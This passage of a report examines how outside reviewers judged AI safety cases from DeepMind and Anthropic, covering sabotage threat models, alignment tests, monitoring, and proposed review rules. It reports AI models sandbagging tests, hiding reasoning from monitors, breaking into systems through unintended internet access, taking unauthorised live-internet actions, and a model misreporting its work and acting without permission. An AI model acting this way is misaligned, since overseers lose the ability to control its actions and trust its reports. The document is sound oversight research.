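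The reviewers then analyzed for themselves how severe harm might happen and sorted the possibilities into two classes. In the first, a current model weakens the company's safety systems, either deliberately or because staff rely on it too much, and a later model takes advantage. In the second, a model does the harm directly, either because it has bad objectives or because people have made mistakes such as giving it too much access. In three scenarios that began with human error, the reviewers judged stealth and situational awareness helpful but not necessary. If they are right, the model could cause severe harm even if all of DeepMind's test results were correct.

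The reviewers devised these scenarios themselves. They called them "moderately plausible" in the absence of further safeguards, but they had no data on how often such mistakes happen at Google and little information about its actual safeguards. Their hazard analysis was therefore almost as informal as the one they criticised. It shows that DeepMind should have discussed these routes, but not that the routes are likely.

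Two team members searched the argument for defeaters, or reasons it might fail. Each took one branch and then criticised the other's work. They listed 20 defeaters, and they say DeepMind had already noted ten of them. These included doubts about whether the tests resembled real sabotage and whether the model might have done badly on purpose.

So the authors had found half of the listed problems before any outsider looked, and they had published them, unlike the managers who kept quiet about the Nimrod's open hazards. But they did not estimate how much risk the defeaters left or explain why that risk was acceptable. They wrote only that they expected the case to hold in the near future. Under Assurance 2.0, ten acknowledged but unanswered defeaters leave the top-level claim unsupported.

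### Weighing the evidence and arguing the other side

The reviewers also tried to weigh the test results with confirmation theory, which asks how much more likely a result would be if a claim were true than if it were false. For a claim C and evidence E, one measure is the likelihood ratio:

P(E | C) / P(E | not C)

Suppose a model without situational awareness fails a test 95% of the time, while a model with it fails 80% of the time because it is clumsy with software tools. A failure is then only about 1.2 times (0.95 / 0.80) as likely from the model without situational awareness, so the reviewer learns very little from it. These figures are invented; Barrett and colleagues gave none, because the probabilities would have been too subjective and the tests overlapped.

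Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests measured much the same thing: whether the model noticed that it had to change a configuration file to finish a task. The reviewers therefore counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. They thought two of the five stealth tests gave real support to DeepMind's claim. They were less consistent about two others, calling them uninformative in one appendix and weak evidence against the claim in another. Overall, they found moderate support for the claim that the model did badly at the abilities these tests measured, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in use.

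The two people who did this step found it the least useful. They said that it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but that the outputs were "not directly useful", and they recommended it only if time permits. They also skipped a check of established theories, because DeepMind had cited none, and did not estimate their confidence in the conclusion, because there is little point while an argument has open defeaters.

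Their last step was to write counter-cases. A counter-case combines several objections and their evidence into an argument that the safety case has not justified its conclusion. Its authors do not have to show that the system is dangerous. The team wrote three:

- The tests cannot show that the model lacks the two capabilities.
- DeepMind has not shown that human oversight of AI works as well as human oversight of employees.
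- Tests of a model are not enough without evidence about how the company controls changes, trains its safety staff and resists commercial pressure.

A counter-case shows which objections reinforce each other, and this is hard to see in a list of 20. It also gives the developer something definite to answer. But it can be as one-sided as a safety case, and the first of these sets a standard that no test of an AI model could meet. The reviewers wrote that systems capable of severe harm typically have to show a failure probability of around one in a billion. If a system passes *n* independent, realistic tests without failing, the highest failure rate *p* that is still plausible at 95% confidence comes from

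(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

DeepMind would need about three billion such tests to show a rate of one in a billion. This is a good reason not to rely on tests alone, but it applies to every developer and is weak evidence about the quality of DeepMind's work. The reviewers accepted that the gaps they found reflected the state of the field.

### DeepMind's position

The published review contains no reply from DeepMind, and the company does not appear to have answered it publicly. The closest thing to a statement of its position is the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which came out five months before the review. In it, the company used the same two-capability argument for a newer model, which solved 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges.

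Google DeepMind called its approach to this risk exploratory and said it had not yet set explicit criteria for how much of the risk it would accept. This partly answers the complaint that the purpose was unclear. Google DeepMind also limited the claim to three kinds of sabotage, which is narrower than the wording the reviewers had objected to. But it referred readers to the 2025 paper for the threat modelling. When the reviewers later looked in that paper for evidence about human oversight, they found only a short paragraph.

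### What AI developers took from older industries

According to the March 2026 critique by Feakins and colleagues, most AI safety cases share some of these gaps. AI researchers adopted the name, the diagrams and the basic idea of a structured argument, and justified the method by its long record in other industries. Feakins and colleagues reply that this record is relevant only if AI safety cases also use the techniques behind it, and that many of those techniques are missing.

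In the older industries, engineers begin a safety case when they start developing a system and update it until the system is retired. They base it on continuing risk management, in which they log hazards, remove the ones they can, reduce the others and document the remaining risk. Feakins and colleagues use an example from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which reported that a training method had cut the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Someone would still have to decide whether the remaining rate was acceptable. Nobody had visibly made such a decision about the doubts in DeepMind's case.

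Both groups of critics also found that AI researchers had placed evidence directly under a claim with no argument to connect them. Feakins and colleagues cite an earlier safety case sketch that did this for the claim that a system posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, and Barrett's team found the same omission in DeepMind's diagram. This omission is easy to overlook because the boxes and arrows are all in place.

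Both groups also agree that a company's organisation matters. Feakins and colleagues think that arguments about culture and training may be needed more for more capable systems, though some AI researchers have implied that they are relevant only to weaker ones. The agreement between the two groups should not count for too much, since both come largely from the same profession and would probably find its traditions missing from anyone else's work. Feakins and colleagues expect many of the profession's quantitative methods to work poorly on systems as unpredictable as language models.

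They are also wary of a proposal that reviewers should read a "risk case" alongside each safety case. They point out that Haddon-Cave meant his Risk Case to replace the safety case, and that the MOD considered the idea and rejected it. Counter-cases avoid some of this difficulty, because the reviewers write them and the developer remains responsible for a single document.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has objected to AI safety cases in general, arguing that they harm people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development. That fairly describes good practice in aviation, but Greenblatt's objection still applies to a safety case written shortly before a release.

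### What a careful reader could find

Before the structured review began, each member of Barrett's team read the safety case alone and wrote down any doubts. Taken together, these notes already contained many of the final findings. Members with more experience of AI and safety engineering had spotted more. The structured review mostly made the objections more precise and supplied evidence for them.

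| Finding | What the reviewers needed |
|---|---|
| "Severe harm" has no definition | The text |
| "Internal deployment" could mean all of Google | The text and general knowledge of the company |
| The premise about oversight lacks its threat modelling | The diagram and the text, read together |
| Nine of eleven tests measure much the same ability | The descriptions of the tests |
| A cited work also describes failures without situational awareness | The cited work |
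| Ordinary mistakes have caused severe harm | Knowledge of accidents elsewhere |
| Severe harm may need neither capability | Their own model of the system and its hazards |

The reviewers did not need four months of work to see that the case was incomplete. They wrote that, with closer contact with DeepMind, they could have quickly rejected it for faults found very early and asked for the missing documents. Instead, they spent much of their time building substitutes for records that DeepMind either had not published or did not have.

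The reviewers do not list rerunning DeepMind's tests among their steps, although DeepMind had made the tests public. They assessed what the results implied but took the results largely on trust. This was reasonable for a small team reviewing work by a named and reputable author, but a similar review would not have caught a false number like the leak limit in the Idaho chapter.

AI drafting would change which faults such a team finds first. If DeepMind had asked a model to improve the document, the model could have added a dollar threshold for severe harm, a precise description of the deployment and a ten-page section titled "Threat modelling". The threshold and the description would improve the document if the company meant to abide by them, but the ten-page section might describe an analysis that nobody had done.

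Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) have since warned, in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, that AI-generated documents can look coherent when no person understands the system behind them. They applied DeepMind's argument to a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its machines, but withdrew the justification for human oversight inherited from DeepMind's case and redeveloped that part of the argument. A real customer relying on a supplier's polished safety case would need to know that the justification was missing before deciding to do the same.

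## Anthropic's risk reports and their human and AI reviewers

Barrett's team worked mostly from public documents and spent much of its time finding substitutes for records it could not see. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has given some reviewers far more access. METR, which tests AI systems, has used confidential material to review all or part of three Anthropic risk reports since 2025. In August 2026, Anthropic also published Claude's critique of the company's newest report.

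### The 2025 pilot

Anthropic wrote its first risk report as practice. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, would require a written argument about the dangers of more capable future models, and the company had never completed one. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) covers only sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and contribute to a later catastrophe. It rates the risk from Claude Opus 4 as very low but not fully negligible.

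Anthropic chose the name "risk report" because "safety case" might imply that it had reached a risk level fixed in advance, whereas it was only describing the existing level. Haddon-Cave preferred "Risk Case" for a similar reason. However, a description without a fixed limit is harder to refute. Buhl and colleagues' first sketch set a numerical limit, so a critic can argue that a system exceeds it. It is much less clear what would show that a risk is not "very low".

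METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists what its reviewers could see: the unredacted report, a draft review by an internal Anthropic team, sample data from earlier tests, and the evidence behind an earlier decision about Opus 4's capabilities. The reviewers sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions they expected their judgement to rest on, interviewed key employees, and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

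METR judged the redactions small and justified, and confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred. Two of them mattered to METR's own assessment. One concerned how much more computation had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model, and the other concerned how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. Readers of the public version have to take METR's word that this information was reassuring.

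Anthropic's argument rested on three general claims: that Opus 4 was unreliable at long and complex tasks, that it could not reliably hide its reasoning during such tasks, and that it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. METR agreed with the first and mostly agreed with the other two. Its main objection was that the model might act on a bad aim by something like instinct, without writing out any reasoning for Anthropic to read. METR thought this unlikely, given Opus 4's limited abilities and its own experience with earlier models, and accepted Anthropic's conclusion.

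Some of METR's smaller objections resemble those that other reviewers raised about DeepMind's safety case. Anthropic had cited how easily people could trick Opus 4 as a sign that the model could not carry out complicated plans. METR thought that being easy to trick had little to do with the ability to carry out such plans. It also asked Anthropic to specify which evidence was critical, so that readers would know which results could overturn the conclusion.

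Anthropic (2025) completed its main draft on 20 August and published the report on 28 October, after several rounds of revision with both groups of reviewers. Anyone who read only the final documents therefore saw a report that the reviewers had already helped to correct. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones.

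### Why METR reviewed two versions

In February 2026, Anthropic published a second sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic (2026) explained that it was becoming hard to show that its models had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that this took more subjective judgement than the company liked. It had therefore promised a sabotage report for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not it crossed the threshold.

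METR received one version dated 11 February and another on 3 March, and published a review of each. It did the same in May for part of Anthropic's next report. Both times, METR advised readers to use the first review, which judged the report as originally received. The second review covered the changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the public version.

The two reviews are useful for different purposes. The corrected report matters most for judging how large the risk is, but readers need the original to judge whether Anthropic can write a sound report without help, because a review of the corrected text alone would credit Anthropic with the reviewer's work.

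### March and May 2026

According to its contents list, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 starts with what experience with earlier models would lead the company to expect, then presents the company's tests of the new model's alignment, and then argues that the model could not have undermined those tests.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) is based on the unredacted report and other materials. METR's main disagreement with Anthropic was about how much the alignment tests could detect. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it, and METR thought this might have weakened the results. METR also noted some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more.

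METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It said that several supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments, and that it was more confident because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

In May, METR reviewed one section of the February 2026 Risk Report, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. Anthropic again supplied non-public material. This time METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

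Much of the dispute concerned a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and said its own research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no", which matters in a small survey because each answer is a large share of the evidence. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before it could automate all of it.

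METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the original report. It agreed with the conclusion because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR still judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

METR therefore accepted Anthropic's conclusion all three times, but for increasingly different reasons.

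| Report | Main dispute | How far the report itself persuaded METR |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 2025 | Harmful aims that leave no written reasoning | Enough to support the conclusion |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | How much the alignment tests could detect | Weak in places, with public use adding confidence |
| Automated research, February 2026 | A small staff survey | Not enough |

A headline such as "METR agrees that risk is very low" would fit every row of the table, but only the last column helps a reader judge the documents. Both 2026 reviews also used evidence that did not exist when Anthropic released Opus 4.6. Weeks of uneventful use are evidence against frequent or blatant misbehaviour, but much weaker evidence against patient sabotage, which would produce no incident until much later.

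### The August 2026 report

The February Risk Report was the first under a new version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires the company to publish one every three to six months, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic promised only to "work towards a practice of" seeking outside review, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. In April, Anthropic published an update on a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it would ask everyone who saw the redacted text, inside or outside the company, whether the redactions were appropriate.

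The next full report, published on 14 August, was 186 pages long and covered events up to 15 July. Anthropic rated catastrophic risk from misaligned models as low, up from very low in February. It also rated the risks from automated research and from chemical and biological weapons as low, with more uncertainty about some of them.

Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons in May. The threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" dangerous people, and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In August, Anthropic wrote that its models might give significant help but did not meet the new threshold. It said the revision tracked the real danger more closely, which may be true, but a finding of "below the threshold" can no longer be compared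 directly with one from February.

The misalignment section is the most formal argument in the series. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) reconstructs it. Anthropic listed eight ways in which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as undermining safety research or influencing decisions in a major government. It then divided misalignment into three kinds and estimated the risk from each as

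risk = probability that it exists × harm if it exists × share of that harm nobody prevents

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown and severe, in most situations | Very low | Not given | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and severe, in particular situations | Low once combined with harm | (combined) | Low |

Most of these entries depend on Anthropic's Claim 1, that its models are unlikely to be able to undermine oversight without anyone noticing. If that is right, seeing nothing alarming is good evidence that nothing alarming is happening. Anthropic recognised that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

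Two further claims are the basis for leaving out everything that is not in the table. The first is that the eight routes to catastrophe are enough to consider, which is the same kind of assumption the coding-assistant case relied on. The second is that there is little risk of someone deliberately making a model misaligned.

### Objections that Anthropic accepted

In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz went through the August report section by section. He was grateful for it and wrote that he had been wrong to doubt the value of such reports. But he complained that Anthropic several times "essentially concedes" versions of his objections without changing its conclusions.

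Claim 1 is one example. Anthropic admitted that it might be wrong about its models' hidden abilities, since they would be hidden, and still used the claim to support most of the argument. Another example is its assessment of novel biological weapons. Anthropic called a catastrophe highly unlikely because it would take three separate unlikely events, the first being a well-resourced attempt to design such a weapon. Mowshowitz pointed out that Anthropic also thought such attempts were probably already under way. The two statements are compatible because Anthropic's estimate of 1% to 10% applied to each potential attacker. With enough attackers, at least one attempt becomes likely, so "three unlikely events" is a misleading summary.

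A company can accept an objection and still reasonably decide that it makes little difference, but the company then has to estimate how much. DeepMind also failed to do this for the ten doubts it had acknowledged.

Mowshowitz's sharpest objection is to the second row of the table. Anthropic thought it somewhat likely that someone would prevent the harm from widespread unknown misalignment. He replied that if such misalignment existed, Anthropic would have failed to detect it and so would probably fail to prevent the harm.

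An example with invented numbers supports his point. Suppose Claim 1 has a 10% chance of being false. If it is true, there is a 1% chance of this misalignment, and 10% of the harm goes unprevented. If it is false, there is a 20% chance of the misalignment, and 90% of the harm goes unprevented. On average, 18% of the harm would go unprevented. But if the misalignment does exist, Claim 1 is probably false, and the share rises to 65%. The formula requires this higher figure, but a developer that thinks about its safeguards in ordinary conditions will tend to supply the average.

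He also doubted that Anthropic would notice misbehaviour as reliably as it claimed. In one set of evaluations, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and broke into real systems on three occasions. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

Anthropic raised the overall rating from very low to low because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain, although it wrote that its arguments "likely still support" the older rating. In one of these incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic had not yet read the transcripts, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

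Choosing the more cautious rating was sensible, but it means the long argument did not determine the answer. Mowshowitz also noticed that the argument could not have supported "very low", because Anthropic rated one component, deliberately engineered misalignment, as low, and the total risk cannot be smaller than one of its parts. He was inclined to call the overall risk medium, though he admitted that the labels have no strict definitions.

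*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* was milder. It found the case against widespread hidden misalignment reasonable overall, but called many of the arguments hand-wavy because they relied on best guesses or on not having seen signs of trouble. In September, Anthropic again rated the risk low when it released Claude Fable 5.1.

### A safeguard that was off for eleven months

Anthropic uses programs called classifiers to block answers that could help someone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people, vetted only by outside vendors, produced around 133 million exchanges there. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging that would have shown what the classifiers flagged.

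The two sabotage reports did not depend on this safeguard. METR noted that the pilot did not aim to cover help with biological weapons, and the Opus 4.6 report was also about sabotage. The February 2026 Risk Report did assess weapons, and Anthropic rated the risk very low while the classifiers were still off. In August, Anthropic wrote that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and corrected the rating to low. If discovering the gap was enough to change the rating, the original rating had relied, at least tacitly, on nobody having such unfiltered access.

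METR's May review did not cover the weapons section. A reviewer who read that section closely might still have missed the problem, because it contained no claim they could dispute about the contractors' platforms. In the Nimrod case, Hazard H73 was at least listed in the log. To find this problem, a reviewer would have had to ask for a list of everyone who could use the models and check whether the classifiers were running for each group.

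Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the retained transcripts for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and another 378 came from red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful answers so that the company can fix the weakness. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found a few conversations with both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

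The red-teaming transcripts are the weak point of this check. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026, someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, including as a red-teamer. Such a person's conversations would have looked like ordinary work. Staff read 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts, so they would have had about an 8% chance of reading a single malicious one.

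Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short and serious help would take weeks of repeated exchanges. Mowshowitz is less sure, because someone who lacks only one piece of information may need only one answer. He and Anthropic agree that the larger worry is other undiscovered mistakes, which a mistake this size makes more likely. In the same month, Anthropic learned from an outside tip about another failure, in which a few contractors had used models outside their assigned work.

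The disclosure is also evidence in Anthropic's favour, because the company lowered its earlier rating and published a damaging fact that outsiders had little chance of finding.

### Claude Mythos 5 as reviewer

Anthropic gave an instance of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code. According to The Next Web, Claude was instructed to judge whether the draft misrepresented, left out or unnecessarily redacted anything the company knew. It finished in 24 minutes.

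Claude's review began with a conflict of interest: "I am a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models." It called the section it had examined candid and largely faithful, then made three criticisms:

- One part was "more reassuring than the full record supports".
- Anthropic relied on a mechanism for keeping certain material out of its training data, but the mechanism had failed repeatedly and some evaluations had leaked into the data.
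- Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that Claude considered among the most informative about the models' alignment. Claude thought the company could have published an abstract version.

The review also disclosed that some senior people at Anthropic had argued for raising the risk level and others against it, and that the decision was "genuinely contested".

Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time. It published the report with the incident still redacted. The Next Web does not mention any changes to the text in response to the review.

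Claude had access to some information that METR lacked, because it could search Anthropic's own conversations, while METR receives what Anthropic chooses to send and what METR knows to ask for. A human outsider would have had trouble discovering the disagreement over the rating or judging how informative a fully redacted incident was.

Mythos 5 had very little independence as a reviewer, though. Anthropic trained it, wrote its instructions, chose what it could read and decided to publish the result. It was also one of the models under assessment, and its behaviour in the British test had helped to change the rating.

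Relying on Claude's favourable verdict is also circular. The misalignment section argues that Claude models probably do not deceive the people who oversee them, and the verdict is worth something only if that is true. A deceptive model would also write a favourable verdict, so this one is almost no evidence about whether Claude models deceive their overseers.

The criticisms are more useful because people can check them without trusting Claude. Mowshowitz describes a separate part of the report that supports the second criticism. In it, Anthropic admits that it again trained models on transcripts it meant to exclude, partly because misconfigured filters went unnoticed for several generations of models. The third criticism gives an outside reviewer something specific to request.

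A company could also run such a review ten times in an afternoon and publish the mildest result, so readers need to know how many times it was run. A review by another developer's model would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but not the errors that models from different companies share.

Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, has had the power to request an external review of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewer. The Trust had not used this power for the August report by the time it came out, and Mowshowitz thought it should do so next time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August, announced plans for METR to review that summer's security incidents independently.

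### Claude's part in the evidence

The pilot report lists four authors and two internal reviewers, all human. Neither The Next Web nor Mowshowitz mentions any disclosure by Anthropic that Claude drafted the August report, but neither was investigating this.

Claude's part in producing the evidence is better documented. Sonnet 5 decided which of the contractors' transcripts a human should read. Other Claude models monitor Anthropic's internal use of AI for misbehaviour and pass the most worrying cases to researchers. A Mythos model also checked Anthropic's training tasks for any that might reward a model for seeking power.

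No human team could read 133 million exchanges, so without a model for the first pass, Anthropic could have searched only a small sample or nothing. But in each of these jobs, the model also decides what people will not look at. If Sonnet 5 failed to recognise a kind of dangerous conversation, it would have left no entry for staff to read, and Mythos 5 would have found nothing about it in the company's documents. Anthropic could test for this by adding known harmful transcripts to the exchanges and counting how many Sonnet 5 flags.

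## Review rules that do not rest on how convincing the document is

A company that counts how many planted transcripts a model flags learns something it could not learn from a well-written report. Some proposed rules for reviewing safety cases likewise give the reviewer information that does not depend on how well the document is written. Most of these rules have little experimental support, and a company could follow any of them as a mere formality.

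### Looking for hazards before opening the case

Part of Leveson's objection was that a reviewer who opens the safety case first starts with the developer's list of hazards. She could instead get a description of the system, write her own list, and only then read the case. For the coding assistant, she would draw every connection between the sandbox and the company's other computers and ask what could pass along each one. She would have a fair chance of finding the build script even though the case omits it.

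Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers do such an analysis and compare it with the developer's. They used one in their review of DeepMind's safety case to find the scenarios in which a model could cause severe harm without stealth or situational awareness. But they had all read the case already, so their experience does not show that doing the analysis first works better. They also want reviewers to judge for themselves how much rigour the system's dangers require. They borrowed a method for this from the car industry. It considers how severe the harm could be, how exposed people are to it and how well someone could control the situation.

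Listing the hazards independently takes reviewers who know both the technology and the history of accidents, and such people are scarce. The reviewer also depends on the developer's description of the system, which may leave out the build script too, so she should check the actual network settings. The exercise becomes a formality if she asks a chatbot for a standard list of hazards and reports that the case covers it. A regulator could require her to submit her list before she receives the case, then explain every difference between the two.

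### A required case against release

Barrett's team chose to write counter-cases, but a regulator could require one for every safety case. The counter-case's writer would argue that the developer has not justified release. This would offset the confirmation bias of the safety case's author, whose job is to argue that release is justified. The debate experiments give this some support, though only on questions with known answers.

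The main drawbacks of requiring a counter-case are the skilled people it takes and the delay while the developer answers false alarms. A launch team that writes its own counter-case will tend to pick objections it can already answer, and a model can produce those in minutes. Even sincere objections may lead only to better wording, as they mostly did in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment. So for each serious objection, the developer should have to show what it changed in the system or what new evidence it collected.

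### Records, systems and staff

Nobody could tell from the Idaho draft alone that its leak limit was wrong. A reviewer needs the original records to catch false figures, and access to the system and its engineers to catch omissions.

This remedy has the best practical support, which comes from the contrast between what METR could check with confidential material and what Barrett's team could check without it. Barrett and colleagues want reviewers to receive at least the documents in which the developer identified hazards, estimated risks and derived safety requirements. They also ask for a description that makes clear whether "the model" includes its memory, tools and safeguards.

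Talking with staff can also help reviewers. OpenAI had accidentally graded some models' written reasoning during training, which could teach a model to write reasoning that earns a good grade instead of reasoning people can monitor. The company published an analysis of whether this had done damage. In Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, an outside reviewer mostly agreed with the analysis and said that discussions with OpenAI and Redwood staff had substantially informed the review.

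Access puts trade secrets and security at some risk. It is also of little use if the developer hands over 10,000 files without a guide, or chooses which engineers the reviewer meets. The reviewer should choose the engineers herself and trace some randomly chosen claims back to the original record. Suppose a case cites 50 figures and she traces ten. If five of the 50 are false, she has about a 69% chance of catching at least one, which would be a good reason to check the rest. If only one is false, her chance is 20%. Random checks are therefore much better at exposing careless drafting than at exposing a single wrong leak limit, so she should also always trace the figures on which the conclusion depends.

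### A person who can explain the argument

Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to assemble a growing share of a developer's safety assessments, and to gradually adopt concepts and structures that people find unfamiliar. A developer could then submit a case that nobody at the company understands. To prevent this, a regulator could require a named person to explain the argument in conversation, without the document or help from an AI. The reviewer might ask what would make Claim 5 false, which test worried the security team most, and what would change if the company bought a new server.

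Questioning would quickly have exposed the people who signed off the Nimrod safety case without reading it. Apart from such examples, there is little evidence for this remedy. The main argument for it is that safety depends on engineers' understanding, which a conversation tests more directly than a document does.

An interview takes a few days of senior engineers' time. A large system may need a different person for each branch of the argument, plus one who can explain how the branches fit together. Some engineers who know their system well explain it badly, and a fluent manager may recite what she has memorised. If the company knows the questions beforehand, it will rehearse the answers, and if it only has to name someone, that person will do no more than sign the document.

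### Length limits

The experiments on persuasion and on debate both support length limits, though none of them involved a safety case. A limit would at least stop a developer from filling the reviewer's time with text that took no effort to write. "Succinct" was also the first of Haddon-Cave's SHAPED principles.

A page limit gives the author an excuse to leave out the build script, and a subtle danger may take ten pages to explain. A developer can also get around the limit by submitting a 20-page case with 600 pages of appendices. The limit should therefore cover everything the reviewer must read to follow the argument, but not the test records, which should stay complete and available to her.

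### Disclosing what AI wrote

DEWR might have checked more than links and page numbers if Deloitte had disclosed that it used AI. A reviewer who knows that AI drafted a document would also have reason not to take polished writing as a sign that the team knows its system.

No study described so far shows that labeling a document as AI-assisted makes reviewers more careful. Such a label is easy to add, but once every company prints "prepared with AI assistance" on the cover, reviewers learn nothing from it. They would learn more from a record of who checked each section, what they checked it against, how many drafts the AI produced, and why the author chose this one. The record should also cover how AI was used to produce and grade the evidence, which a label on the text would miss. Software could keep most of this record automatically, but an employee could still mark a section as checked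 without checking it.

### Review by another developer's model

A reviewing model from another developer has no obvious stake in the result, but Kim and colleagues' study suggests that it may still share some of the drafting model's blind spots. Removing the drafting model's name may not make the review blind, because models can detect authorship from subtle clues, as Bowkis and colleagues note.

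Such a review costs little to run, but the developer has to show confidential material to a competitor's product, so the review would need to run on a secure computer that the competitor cannot access. To keep the developer from seeking out a lenient verdict, a regulator can choose the model and instructions itself and ask for the output of every run. The regulator should treat the output as a list of possible defeaters for people to investigate, and give little weight to any overall grade.

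### Estimating what the reviewers missed

A regulator cannot learn from any of these remedies how many flaws remain. One way to estimate the number is to plant known flaws in a copy of the draft and count how many the reviewers find. Software engineers call this error seeding.

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Someone plants 20 flaws, and the reviewers find 14 of them, or 70%. They also find 21 real flaws. If they found real flaws at the same rate, then

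real flaws = 21 / 0.70 = 30

and about nine are still in the document. Like capture-recapture, the method uses what people found to estimate what nobody found. It is imprecise with only 20 planted flaws. Finding 14 is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 48% to 86%, which would put the total between about 25 and 44.

The estimate is also too optimistic if real flaws are harder to see than planted ones, which they probably are. The person who plants the flaws can use only those she can think of, and a wrong number is much easier to insert than a mistaken theory. The author has already removed the real flaws that were easy to notice, and any selection for reviewers' approval removes more of them.

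Suppose that the document really contains 50 flaws, of which 20 are fairly obvious and 30 are subtle:

| Flaws | Number | Share found | Found | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | 20 | 70% | 14 | 6 |
| Real, fairly obvious | 20 | 90% | 18 | 2 |
| Real, subtle | 30 | 10% | 3 | 27 |

The reviewers again find 14 planted flaws and 21 real ones, so the formula again estimates 30 real flaws, nine of them unfound. But 29 are actually unfound, nearly all of them subtle. The regulator should therefore treat the estimate of nine as close to a minimum.

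Planting harder flaws would narrow the gap. For example, someone could plant an omission by taking a case that discusses the build script and deleting every mention of the script. Specialists have to spend time devising good flaws, and someone has to destroy the altered copy afterwards, or a planted leak limit could end up in the final document. A developer that plants its own flaws can choose obvious ones and report that its reviewers caught 95%, so an outsider should plant them and publish examples after the review.

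### Deciding in advance what would stop a release

With all the remedies so far, a developer can still accept an objection and launch anyway. It could instead commit, before the tests begin, to delaying the launch if they produce certain results. The company with the coding assistant might write that if an outside tester changes any file outside the sandbox within two weeks, it will not launch until it has fixed the cause and a new tester has tried and failed.

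AI developers have long made looser promises of this kind. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covered three companies' policies, which set conditions for halting development and deployment. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before deployment for systems that reach a "High" level of dangerous capability, and also during development for those that reach "Critical".

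Test results do sometimes stop a release. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. But Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, described the decision as part of the "normal course" of business, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Customers would not have wanted such a model, so the cancellation does not show that a safety rule would stop a model they did want.

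Under a fixed rule, a safe system may fail a badly chosen test. A company can also easily evade the rule if it can choose a test that no model will fail, retest until a model passes, or move the threshold. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk did not increase. OpenAI's management makes the final decision after its safety advisers give their recommendations. An outside body could keep a dated copy of the rule so that everyone can see whether the company changes it after the results arrive.

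### Illinois: a compulsory audit without a veto

Illinois has the first American law requiring large AI developers to hire outside auditors, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Under SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must commission an audit every year from 2028.

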